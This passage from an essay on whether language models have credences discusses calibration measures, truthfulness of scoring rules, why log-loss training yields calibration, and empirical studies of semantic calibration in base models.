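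Full calibration is the strongest standard, but it is hard to test. If a forecaster rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 286 possible forecasts for a question with four options and 92,378 for one with ten. Most of them would never occur in a test of normal size.

Someone's credences also cover the answers they reject. If a model is 60% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a top-answer score doesn't measure how it divides the other 40%. Class-wise calibration works for rain and snow but not for multiple-choice quizzes, where option A is a different claim in each question. If each letter from A to D is right a quarter of the time, a model could be class-wise calibrated by always giving each letter 25%. A better check would treat every option as a separate claim, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", and measure how often the claims given 10% are true, how often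 those given 20% are true, and so on. A model that gives every option 25% would still pass, so the check also has to include resolution.

### Do the measures reward honesty?

Seidenfeld objected in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration scores can reward misreporting. In more recent work, a measure is called truthful if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) that, apart from proper scoring rules, all the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful.

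A weather version of their example shows why. In each three-day cycle, the first day is wet or dry with equal probability, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this gives rain probabilities of 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, the number of wet first days will differ from 50 by about four on average, so her expected ECE is about 0.013.

A dishonest forecaster can bring her ECE to exactly 0 by concealing what she knows about one day in three. If the first day is wet, she says 50% again on the second day, though she knows it will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50% again on the third day, though she knows it will be wet. Each cycle then has two forecasts of 50%, and it rains on exactly one of those two days. But her Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

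Haghtalab and colleagues make this trick much less useful by computing the smooth calibration error on a random selection of days. The forecaster doesn't know which of her past errors will count, so she can't reliably cancel them. Her expected score from honest reports is then at most a constant multiple of the best she could achieve.

Most tests of language models don't reveal outcomes along the way, so a forecaster can't correct for past errors. But *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a simpler trick still works. If she replaces all her forecasts with their average, her score on the existing calibration measures never gets worse, whatever the outcomes. For example, suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster gives a different number each time, so without bins her ECE is at least 1/3. If she always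 says 50%, her ECE will be close to 0 in a large sample.

Their own measure removes this incentive. It works as follows:

1. Choose a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and those above it.
2. Add up the errors (forecast minus outcome) on each side.
3. Square the two totals, add them together and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

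If the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total on each side has two parts. The first is the square of the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the true probabilities. The second is due to chance and equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases on that side, where p is the true probability. The two sides together count every case once, so the total chance part is the same whatever the forecaster says. She can reduce only the first part, and honest forecasts make it zero. Ordinary binned measures don't have this property, because chance errors cancel more when many forecasts are put in one bin.

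*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends perfect truthfulness to questions with more than two answers. However, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive after each forecast, no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones can be perfectly truthful.

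Gokul and colleagues illustrate the idea with a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose ten days with a 50% chance of rain precede ten days that are certain to be wet. About one time in a thousand, the first ten days will all be dry, and honest forecasts of 50% will look very bad. The forecaster can then repair her record by saying 50% on the ten wet days too. But this opportunity is rare, and they construct measures under which a forecaster gains almost nothing by being dishonest.

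A truthful measure gives a subject with credences a reason to report them, but it can't show that a system has any. Hartline and colleagues point out that the true probabilities in their theorem can also be read as the forecaster's own beliefs, but this assumes the forecaster has beliefs. Untruthful measures can still weaken the evidence from calibration. Even if a language model isn't trying to lower its ECE, its developers may be, and choosing the version with the lowest ECE can favour one whose confidence hardly varies. That version's reports would then be a worse guide to any credences it has, despite its better score.

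### Measuring calibration with credences in mind

A calibration test used as evidence about credences should score claims rather than words or letters, because credences are about propositions. Semantic calibration, which groups differently worded answers that have the same meaning, is therefore more relevant than calibration on exact wordings. The test should also report results separately for each subject, because a model that knows more about geography than medicine should be more confident about geography if its confidence depends on what it knows. The test should report resolution too, to rule out the possibility that the model gives every answer the same confidence.

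A model could do well on all of this and still have incoherent probabilities. For example, it could give 80% to a claim and, when asked separately, 80% to its negation. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose testing coherence directly. They define an ideal credence function that assigns probabilities to all the ways the world might be, and test whether a model's confidence could have come from any such function. They use the function only as a reference point and do not assume that the model has one.

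Their coherence tests check whether the probabilities of competing answers add up to 1 and whether confidence is consistent across questions that depend on each other. They also check whether rewording a question or answer changes the model's confidence, and they measure calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The main experiment compared three methods of measuring confidence in a reasoning model from the Qwen family: stated confidence, the probability of the token "True", and agreement among 16 sampled answers. On short factual questions, agreement did best. Its binned calibration error, computed with squared gaps, was 0.25, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.70 for the token method. Agreement gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time, while the other two methods did so 60% of the time or less. The model's stated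 confidence was nearly always close to 100%, even for incompatible answers to the same question, so the sum of its confidences in those answers differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

Agreement seemed less coherent when Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with their second steps. For example, the second step of "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" is the easier question "In which country was David Fincher born?" They hold that a coherent model can't be more confident in its answer to the harder version than to the easier one. The Qwen model was more confident in its answer to the harder version on 31% of questions.

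This figure doesn't show that the model has incoherent credences 31% of the time. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption that how often the model gives each answer reflects its credences may be wrong. Keeling and Street also questioned that assumption. Sampling noise will also produce some reversals, since an agreement rate of 70% across 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates agreement.

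A coherent person can also fail this test. Suppose she thinks Fincher and Quentin Tarantino are equally likely to have directed *Fight Club*. She is certain that Tarantino was born in the United States but 50% sure that Fincher was. She should then be 75% confident that the film's director was born there, but 50% confident that Fincher was. We don't know how many of the model's reversals were like this.

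Some failures on coherence tests probably reflect real incoherence, but that doesn't rule out credences in a model any more than it does in people. The tests add the most evidence when a model passes them, because a system that only attaches past frequencies to familiar cases has no obvious way to keep its answers to related questions consistent.

### How fine should the groups be?

Even if calibration within subjects is better evidence than calibration overall, dividing questions into ever smaller groups doesn't keep improving the evidence, because calibration within every group would eventually require knowing the true probability of everything. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that accuracy for every possible group "would essentially require perfect predictions". If each question were its own group, the only calibrated credence in "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" would be 1, because the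 claim is true, and only someone certain of every truth could pass.

Matta and colleagues' criticism of calibration has this problem. They argue that a model can be calibrated on a whole test but badly miscalibrated on part of it, and their example is the part it gets wrong. On the first classifier's 30 wrong answers, its confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 0%. But anyone who is ever unsure and wrong will be miscalibrated on their wrong answers in the same way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight, and the mayor complains that the forecasts for the two sunny days were too high. The complaint is unfair because nobody could have picked out those two days in advance.

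A reasonable limit is to test calibration only on groups that the model could have recognised before learning the answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly use only groups that a limited computation can identify from the available data. Geography and medicine questions qualify because a model can tell which subject a question belongs to. If the model could also recognise in advance the questions it will get wrong, it could lower its confidence on exactly those, so that set doesn't qualify.

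Even with this limit, calibration within subjects can't be a requirement for having credences, since the overconfident economists would fail it in their own subject. Passing the test can still be good evidence of credences. Suppose 40% of systems with credences would pass, and 10% of systems without them. Someone who thought it 30% likely that a model had credences should move to 63% after a pass and to 22% after a failure.

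A much stricter test could be less informative. If 1% of systems with credences and 0.5% of systems without them would pass, a pass would raise the same person's estimate to only 46%. A failure, which would be almost certain either way, would leave it at about 30%.

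## A logistic regression trained on log loss

How easily a system without credences becomes calibrated depends partly on its training. Developers pretrain language models on log loss, a proper scoring rule. One argument for attributing credences to the models is that training on a proper scoring rule yields calibrated probabilities, and that probabilities fitted to the facts in this way do the job of credences. We can test the first step of this argument on a logistic regression, a much simpler program that statisticians fit with the same loss and to which almost nobody would attribute credences.

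### Why log loss favours the true probability

Suppose the true chance of rain is p and a forecaster announces q. Her loss is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, so on average she can expect

expected log loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

To find the best q, we take the slope of this expression as q changes:

slope = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so the true probability is the only forecast that minimizes it. If the true chance is 70%, the expected loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.76 for 90%. The same holds when there are many possible outcomes, such as all the tokens that could come next in a text.

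If a program gave every case its true probability, it would also be calibrated, since 70% of the cases with a true probability of 70% come true in the long run. But training a program on log loss does not guarantee that it will be calibrated. An older version of *Probability calibration*, part of the user guide for the machine learning library scikit-learn, states that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss. The current version states only that it is "more likely" to do so.

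They were right to weaken their claim, because the derivation shows which predictor is best of all possible predictors, but training searches only those that a particular kind of program can express.

### A miscalibrated logistic regression

A logistic regression with one input x computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

A logistic regression converts an input x into a probability the same way a language model at temperature 1 would with only two tokens, whose logits differ by ax + b. Fitting the regression means finding the a and b with the lowest average log loss. For any a and b, the probability plotted against x is a smooth S-shaped curve or a flat line.

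*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best such curve is badly miscalibrated. To adapt it to the clinic, suppose half of the patients are infected and x is a patient's temperature in degrees relative to a reference point. Healthy patients are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and infected patients evenly from −1 to 3. Everyone below −1 is therefore healthy, and everyone above 1 is infected. Half of the patients fall between −1 and 1, where the two groups are equally common and the true probability of infection is therefore 50%.

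The best fit has b = 0 and a of about 1.45, which gives these probabilities:

| Temperature (x) | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 79% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 83% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% |

Of the patients to whom the regression gives about 79%, only half are infected. Yet a perfectly calibrated alternative was available, because setting a and b to zero gives every patient 50%. Training rejects it because its log loss is higher:

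| Predictor | Expected calibration error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.69 |
| Fitted logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.35 |

The fitted curve gains more from separating the sick from the healthy than it loses by being miscalibrated. The true probabilities would have an even lower log loss, but no S-shaped curve can fit them because they jump from 0% to 50% to 100%.

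Logistic regression has a weaker guarantee: at the best fit, its average prediction on the training data equals the overall infection rate. The scikit-learn developers call this the balance property. It holds because if the average were too high, lowering b a little would reduce the loss, and if it were too low, raising b would. But the rain table can also match an overall frequency.

The same problem can affect methods for correcting calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that one common method, which passes a classifier's outputs through a fitted logistic curve, will miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated. This happens because no logistic curve leaves every output unchanged.

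When data are limited, a model can be miscalibrated even if it uses the right family of curves. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regressions with many inputs give probabilities that are too extreme, even when the data follow a logistic curve. The error is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. Training may also fail to find the best predictor in the family. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) points out that training generally finds only a local minimum, and that two strictly proper scoring rules can have very different local minima even though the same predictor is best under both.

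### When no relabelling helps

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss.

To prove this, suppose the predictor is calibrated, and take the cases to which it gives 70%. Since 70% of them come true, no other single number would have a lower average log loss on those cases. The same reasoning applies to every other output, so no relabelling lowers the loss. Now suppose the predictor is miscalibrated and, for example, only 60% of the cases to which it gives 70% come true. Relabelling 70% as 60% lowers the average log loss on those cases from 0.696 to 0.673.

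The logistic regression in the clinic fails this test. Someone could cut the loss from 0.42 to 0.35 by relabelling every output between 19% and 81% as 50%, higher outputs as 100% and lower ones as 0%. Training couldn't make this change because the relabelled curve isn't logistic.

A decision tree avoids this difficulty. It sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 1, and assigns a probability to each final group. Relabelling the groups with different probabilities produces another decision tree, so training can give each group the best probability, which is the frequency of the outcome in that group. The relabelled thermometer is in effect a small decision tree with three groups.

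The condition does not require a predictor to be anywhere near the best possible one, since even the rain table meets it.

Real programs are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with room for error. It allows only gentle relabellings, in which the adjustments to two outputs differ by no more than the outputs themselves do. The post-processing gap is the most that any gentle relabelling could reduce the expected loss. For squared error, it limits the smooth calibration error, the measure under which similar forecasts must get similar weights:

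(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

To see why, let f be a forecast, y the outcome, s the adjustment and c the smooth calibration error. The adjustment changes the squared error from (y − f)² to (y − f)² − 2(y − f)s + s². The average of (y − f)s can't exceed c, and s² is never negative, so no gentle relabelling can lower the average loss by more than 2c. Adjusting each forecast by c times the weight that the auditor gives it lowers the average loss by at least c², because the middle term lowers it by 2c² and the last term raises it by at most c², since no weight is larger than 1.

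Both limits are tight. A forecaster who gives heads 60% on every toss of a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which is exactly the square of that error. The earlier predictor that gave 0.49 to a false case and 0.51 to a true one has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049. Gentle relabelling can move its outputs only as far as 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the squared error by 0.0097, almost twice the smooth calibration error.

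A similar result holds for log loss if the relabelling adjusts logits instead of probabilities. If no gentle relabelling of the logits can lower the log loss by more than 0.02, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. For the theorem to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, training must leave no gentle relabelling that lowers the loss by more than 0.0002.

### Why large networks often qualify

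A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and a few extra layers can compute a gentle relabelling. If a network were badly calibrated, its developers could therefore lower its loss by adding layers and training again. Błasiok and colleagues expect that the developers of the best networks have already made these easy improvements. They also conjecture that ordinary training finds them without extra layers, but stress that this is speculative.

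A similar result holds for idealised training that minimises squared error plus a penalty for complexity. Suppose a gentle relabelling never takes a predictor outside the family and never raises the penalty by more than 0.0001. The best predictor then has a gap of at most 0.0001, since otherwise some relabelling would reduce the squared error by more than it raised the penalty. Its smooth calibration error is therefore at most 0.01.

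That proof assumes unlimited data. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves a version for finite training sets, but finds that the condition on the family often fails. The paper examines in detail models that predict from a case's similarity to training examples. For one type of these models, the condition holds with a single input but fails with several. The paper still obtains a weaker guarantee where the condition fails. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) gives conditions under which two-layer networks and combinations of decision trees become calibrated. All these guarantees are for models far simpler than a modern language model.

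Some large networks were miscalibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, which has five layers, had an expected calibration error of 4.9 percentage points. ResNet, with 110 layers, was more accurate but overconfident, and its expected calibration error was 16.5 points.

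The difference between training loss and test loss explains this. A large network can learn to classify nearly all of its 45,000 training images correctly. After that, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence is justified on the training images but not on new ones. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on them got worse.

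Guo and colleagues corrected most of ResNet's miscalibration by dividing all its logits by a single number, a temperature chosen to minimise log loss on images outside the training set. The calibration error fell from 16.5 points to 1.3. So a very simple relabelling would have lowered the loss on new images, and the network did not meet the theorem's condition there.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found the same pattern across several designs. The networks were almost perfectly calibrated on their training images throughout training. The gap in calibration error between new images and training images was never larger than the gap in error rate. One network that trained repeatedly on 10,000 images was well calibrated on new images early on, when it still got more than 20% of them wrong, but became overconfident as it memorised the training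 set. A network that kept receiving fresh images stayed calibrated to within about five percentage points.

This favours language models, because developers often train them on an enormous amount of text in about one pass. Nearly every passage is therefore new to the model when it is used for training, so lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the test loss.

Scale alone doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86% of images but had a calibration error of 9.4 points. Adjusting the temperature reduced this to 1.6. One possible reason is that developers now add many techniques to prevent memorisation, and some of these train a network to be less confident than log loss alone would.

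### What follows for credence

The first step of the argument from training is therefore true only under certain conditions, but large language models plausibly meet them when they predict text like their training data. This makes calibration less useful as evidence of credences, because the theorem and its proof don't refer to beliefs, evidence or understanding. The theorem applies to decision trees as much as to language models, so a model can have the calibration it explains without having beliefs.

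Many systems without credences are badly calibrated, but this gives the argument little support if those designed and trained like language models are usually well calibrated. The scikit-learn developers report that naive Bayes, a simple classifier, tends to push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while random forests, which average many decision trees, rarely give probabilities near either. Suppose that 85% of systems with credences would pass a calibration test, compared with only 30% of all classifiers without them. Someone who thought it 30% likely that a language model had credences should move to 55% after a pass if they knew only that the model was a classifier. But we also know that it has a flexible design, plenty of data and training on log loss. If 80% of systems without credences would pass under those conditions, the same person should move only to 31%.

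Like the truthful calibration measures, log loss rewards honesty only in a subject that already has credences to report. A logistic regression has no opinion that its output could misreport, and an optimisation program adjusts a and b until the loss stops falling.

Defenders of credences have a good reply, which is that explaining how a state became calibrated doesn't show that it isn't a credence. Suppose an employer pays a weather forecaster according to her log loss, and after years of practice no relabelling of her forecasts would improve her expected score. The theorem then implies that she is calibrated, for the same reason that a decision tree is. We would still say that she has credences about rain and that her training explains why they are good.

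Dretske's account counts a history of correction in a state's favour, and a logistic regression arguably has one, because its errors on the training cases determined a and b. If learning from errors were enough for credence, this model with two fitted parameters would have credences. But it outputs only one number about one kind of question, and it can't combine that number with anything else or act on it.

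The reply therefore shows that training on log loss doesn't rule out credences. But it doesn't restore calibration as evidence for them, because a system trained this way would probably be calibrated whether or not it had them.

Calibration that the theorem does not explain could still help show whether a language model has credences. The theorem guarantees calibration only on cases from the population on which a predictor's loss is low. Hekler and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature on ordinary images could make calibration worse on heavily distorted ones, by 3.4 points for one network. If a model stayed calibrated on unfamiliar material, its calibration there would need some other explanation.

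A logistic regression also differs from a language model in that its output is already the number to relabel. A language model gives probabilities to tokens, and the same answer can begin with many different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, to be calibrated about meanings, a model must implicitly "know" how likely it is to give a certain answer before it has worked out the wording.

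## A base model answering trivia and arithmetic questions

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token, not to report how confident it is in an answer. The simplest way to test its calibration on answers rather than tokens is to make each answer a single token.

### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the calibration of Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and a list of lettered options, and they took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

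The model had to see the options first. Otherwise it would have split probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both correct answers to the same question.

The format also made the task easier because the model only had to weigh a few concrete options against each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. To use that option properly, a model must judge whether each of the other options is true, and a credence in "Washington was the first president" is a judgement of that kind. But when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false, the same model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident. The "none of the above" result may therefore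 reflect trouble with that option rather than a general inability to assess single claims.

Calibration on tokens means little unless the tokens stand for answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it using what is essentially a table of word counts. These models are naturally calibrated on tokens, yet they mostly produce gibberish.

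### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions don't come with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2025 and then at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, tested models on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. For math questions, a program could usually extract and compare the final answers. For the others, they used a second language model to identify which answers meant the same thing.

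The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers name David Fincher, it is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

The tests used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition problems. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. The models came from several families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. There were over 650 evaluations, including those of chatbot versions of the models.

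Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but its answers also agree with each other less often, so its confidence is lower. This makes it harder to treat semantic calibration as a sign of a sophisticated mind, because the weakest models show it about as clearly as the strongest.

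Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The most common answer to a GSM8K problem was almost always right, but it often led the other answers by only a small margin. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at each problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter among different mistakes. The most common answer is then right nearly every time, but the semantic confidence is only 60%. This matches how often a single attempt succeeds, but is much too low as an estimate of how often the most common answer is right.

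Using the same samples to choose an answer and to measure its frequency also introduces a small bias. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one will usually lead by chance, and the leading answer's share will average 56% in 50 samples and 62% in ten. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, remove this bias by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its frequency in another. The bias makes models look more confident than they are, so it can't explain the underconfidence on mathematics.

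### Why training should remove miscalibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain their results by extending the theorem about relabelling from single outputs to groups of texts. In their example, a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Its developers could lower its log loss by making it slightly less likely to give its most common answer to each question.

We can measure the gain by multiplying the probability of every wording of the most common answer by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. This would lower the probability of the most common answer from 70% to 60% and raise the total for all other answers from 30% to 40%. The log loss would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%. On average it would fall by 0.023, the same as when we relabelled the single number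 70% as 60%. The result doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among different wordings.

More generally, let c be the model's confidence and a its accuracy on these questions. If we multiply the probability of every wording of the most common answer by exp(t) and rescale, then

average change in log loss = log(1 − c + c × exp(t)) − a × t

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small adjustment in one direction must lower the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no adjustment lowers the loss. So a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, even one that uses a different t for each level of confidence, would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call this property local loss optimality.

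The theorem isn't specifically about meaning. It holds for any way of sorting texts into groups, such as by their length or first letter, and a model could be calibrated for some groupings but not for others. Which ones it is calibrated for should depend on which adjustments training has already made. The full explanation has three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only the last in the form they need:

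| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model has information about which answer its text is heading towards, the adjustment is easy to learn | A proof that a small addition to the model could compute the adjustment, but not that training would find it |
| If an adjustment is easy to learn and would lower the loss, training has already made it | An assumption, with a proof of a similar result for idealised training |
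| If no such adjustment would lower the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved |

The second step is the conjecture that Błasiok and colleagues made about ordinary training, now applied to adjustments of whole answers.

### Anticipating the answer

The first step is the most relevant to credences. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can reduce the probability of a whole answer only by changing the probabilities of particular tokens, starting with the first.

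Suppose a model asked who directed *Fight Club* begins with "David" 60% of the time and with "It" (as in "It was directed by") 40% of the time. After "David" it goes on to name Fincher 90% of the time, and after "It" only 40% of the time. Overall it names Fincher 70% of the time. To bring this down to 60% with the adjustment above, the model would have to begin as follows:

| First word | Original probability | Continuations that name Fincher | Adjusted probability |
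|---|---|---|---|
| "David" | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| "It" | 40% | 40% | 46% |

It would also have to name Fincher less often after each of these words. The right probability for "David" depends on the figures in the third column, which describe sentences the model hasn't written yet. It also depends on the overall figure of 70%, because a model that was 90% confident might need a different adjustment. Training can easily make such adjustments only if the model's internal activity already contains information about which answers it is likely to give.

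This predicts that models will be miscalibrated when they reason before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues say that models can't predict their final answers before they have finished writing. A model that could predict the result of ten lines of working from the problem alone would have little need to write them out.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by giving base models an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train. They trained the adapted models to give final answers immediately, even where the original model had written out its reasoning, and to give each answer as often as it appeared in the original model's 50 samples. The training did not use the correct answers, so if the original model gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, the adapted model should also give it 70% of the time.

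The experiment tested five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K using all three styles of answer. In most of the 15 cases, the adapter could closely match the original model's distribution of answers, and the original model was well calibrated. The adapter matched the distribution poorly when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration error was high in these same cases. So the researchers could roughly predict which models would be calibrated without knowing the correct answer to any question.

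The evidence is limited to fifteen cases from one family of models on one dataset. Most of the failures involved reasoning, so some other difference between long and short answers might have caused both the poor calibration and the adapter's difficulties. The smallest model's sentences are stronger evidence, because they failed on both measures without any long reasoning. An adapter's success shows only that the distribution of answers is easy to learn from what the model computes, not that the original model used this information when it wrote.

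### Agreement and truth

Even so, these results point to something that the rain table and the relabelled thermometer lacked. The adapter had to produce particular answers with the right frequencies, such as "Fincher" 70% of the time and "Lynch" 20% of the time, whereas the thermometer gave only a number.

However, this information is about the model's own answers, not the truth. Consider a lottery machine that holds 70 red balls and 30 white ones and displays "70% red" before each draw. The display accurately predicts the machine's output, but the machine has no opinion about anything outside itself. Wang and colleagues similarly call semantic confidence "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity", because a model could give the same answer every time and always be wrong.

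Training connects how often a model agrees with itself to how often it is right. On questions like those in its training text, a model that often agreed with itself and was wrong would have a higher loss than necessary. If training has removed such errors, the state that predicts a 70% share for "Fincher" also indicates, fairly reliably, that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. This state is a better candidate for a credence than any we have considered so far in a machine, because it has a definite content and varies with the question. It would do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, at least for familiar questions.

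It isn't clear that the same state plays the other roles of a credence. If a model's anticipation that it will say "Fincher" 70% of the time is a credence, it should also affect whether the model accepts a bet on Fincher, what it says about the claim that Fincher did not direct the film, and how confident it is about where the film's director was born. Nakkiran and colleagues don't test this. Their explanation also covers only the most common answer. They do not expect a model's whole distribution of answers to be calibrated, because the necessary adjustments are too numerous for training to find.

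The adapter's success is still more informative than the calibration score, which training on log loss already led us to expect on familiar questions.

### Familiar questions

Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the kind of text the model was trained on, and nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is so large and varied that models behave as if they had trained on each of the test datasets. They would not expect this to hold for a dataset of common misconceptions, where the usual answer in the training text may be false.

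Even on familiar material, a model with low loss on the training text as a whole could be too confident about trivia and not confident enough about arithmetic, like the earlier classifier whose errors in geography and medicine cancelled out. To be calibrated on both, it must also be able to tell which kind of question it is answering. Nakkiran and colleagues think this condition is easy to meet because their datasets look so different from one another.

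Calibration on several datasets also implies some resolution. Suppose a model gets 70% of TriviaQA questions right and 10% of SimpleQA questions. If it is calibrated on each, its average confidence must be 70% on the first and 10% on the second, so its confidence distinguishes easy datasets from hard ones. On an equal mixture of the two, this difference alone gives a resolution of at least 0.09. But a table listing the model's accuracy on each dataset could also achieve a resolution of 0.09, so we need evidence that the model's confidence also distinguishes easy questions from hard ones within a dataset.

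Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained their models to predict, from the question alone, what share of the answers would be right. The table gives results for the largest model on new questions. The ranking score is the probability that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong, so random predictions would score 0.5.

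| Test questions | Ranking score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Ranking score, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

After training on trivia alone, the model was well calibrated on trivia, which is unsurprising because the researchers had fitted its predictions to outcomes on that task. The results on the other tasks are more informative. The model's predictions still distinguished the arithmetic problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, although nobody had trained it to make such predictions for arithmetic. However, it was often poorly calibrated on the tasks it hadn't been trained on. On stories its predictions were uniformly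 low, and its Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

So resolution held up better than calibration when the questions changed from trivia to arithmetic. If we had looked only at calibration, we would have missed the most interesting evidence in the experiment: something the model learned about its own knowledge of trivia also applied to arithmetic.

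The model may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which general difficulty can't explain. But the effect was small, so general difficulty may still account for much of the resolution.

### Long passages of text

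The evidence for semantic calibration comes from short answers and does not carry over to long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a different kind of calibration, which compares a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the average log loss the model would have if text followed the model's probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance should expect an average log loss of 0.61. If it rains on only 60% of those days, her actual loss is 0.70, so she was overconfident. A loss below 0.61 would mean she was underconfident.

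A language model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues gave base models with up to 72 billion parameters the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, short stories and computer programs, and had them generate up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the models' log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. On their own text, their entropy per token kept rising and ended well above the log loss.

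The likely cause is that errors accumulate. A model learns to continue human writing, but when it generates text it has to continue its own. Sooner or later it produces an unusual token, which makes the passage less like its training data and further unusual tokens more likely.

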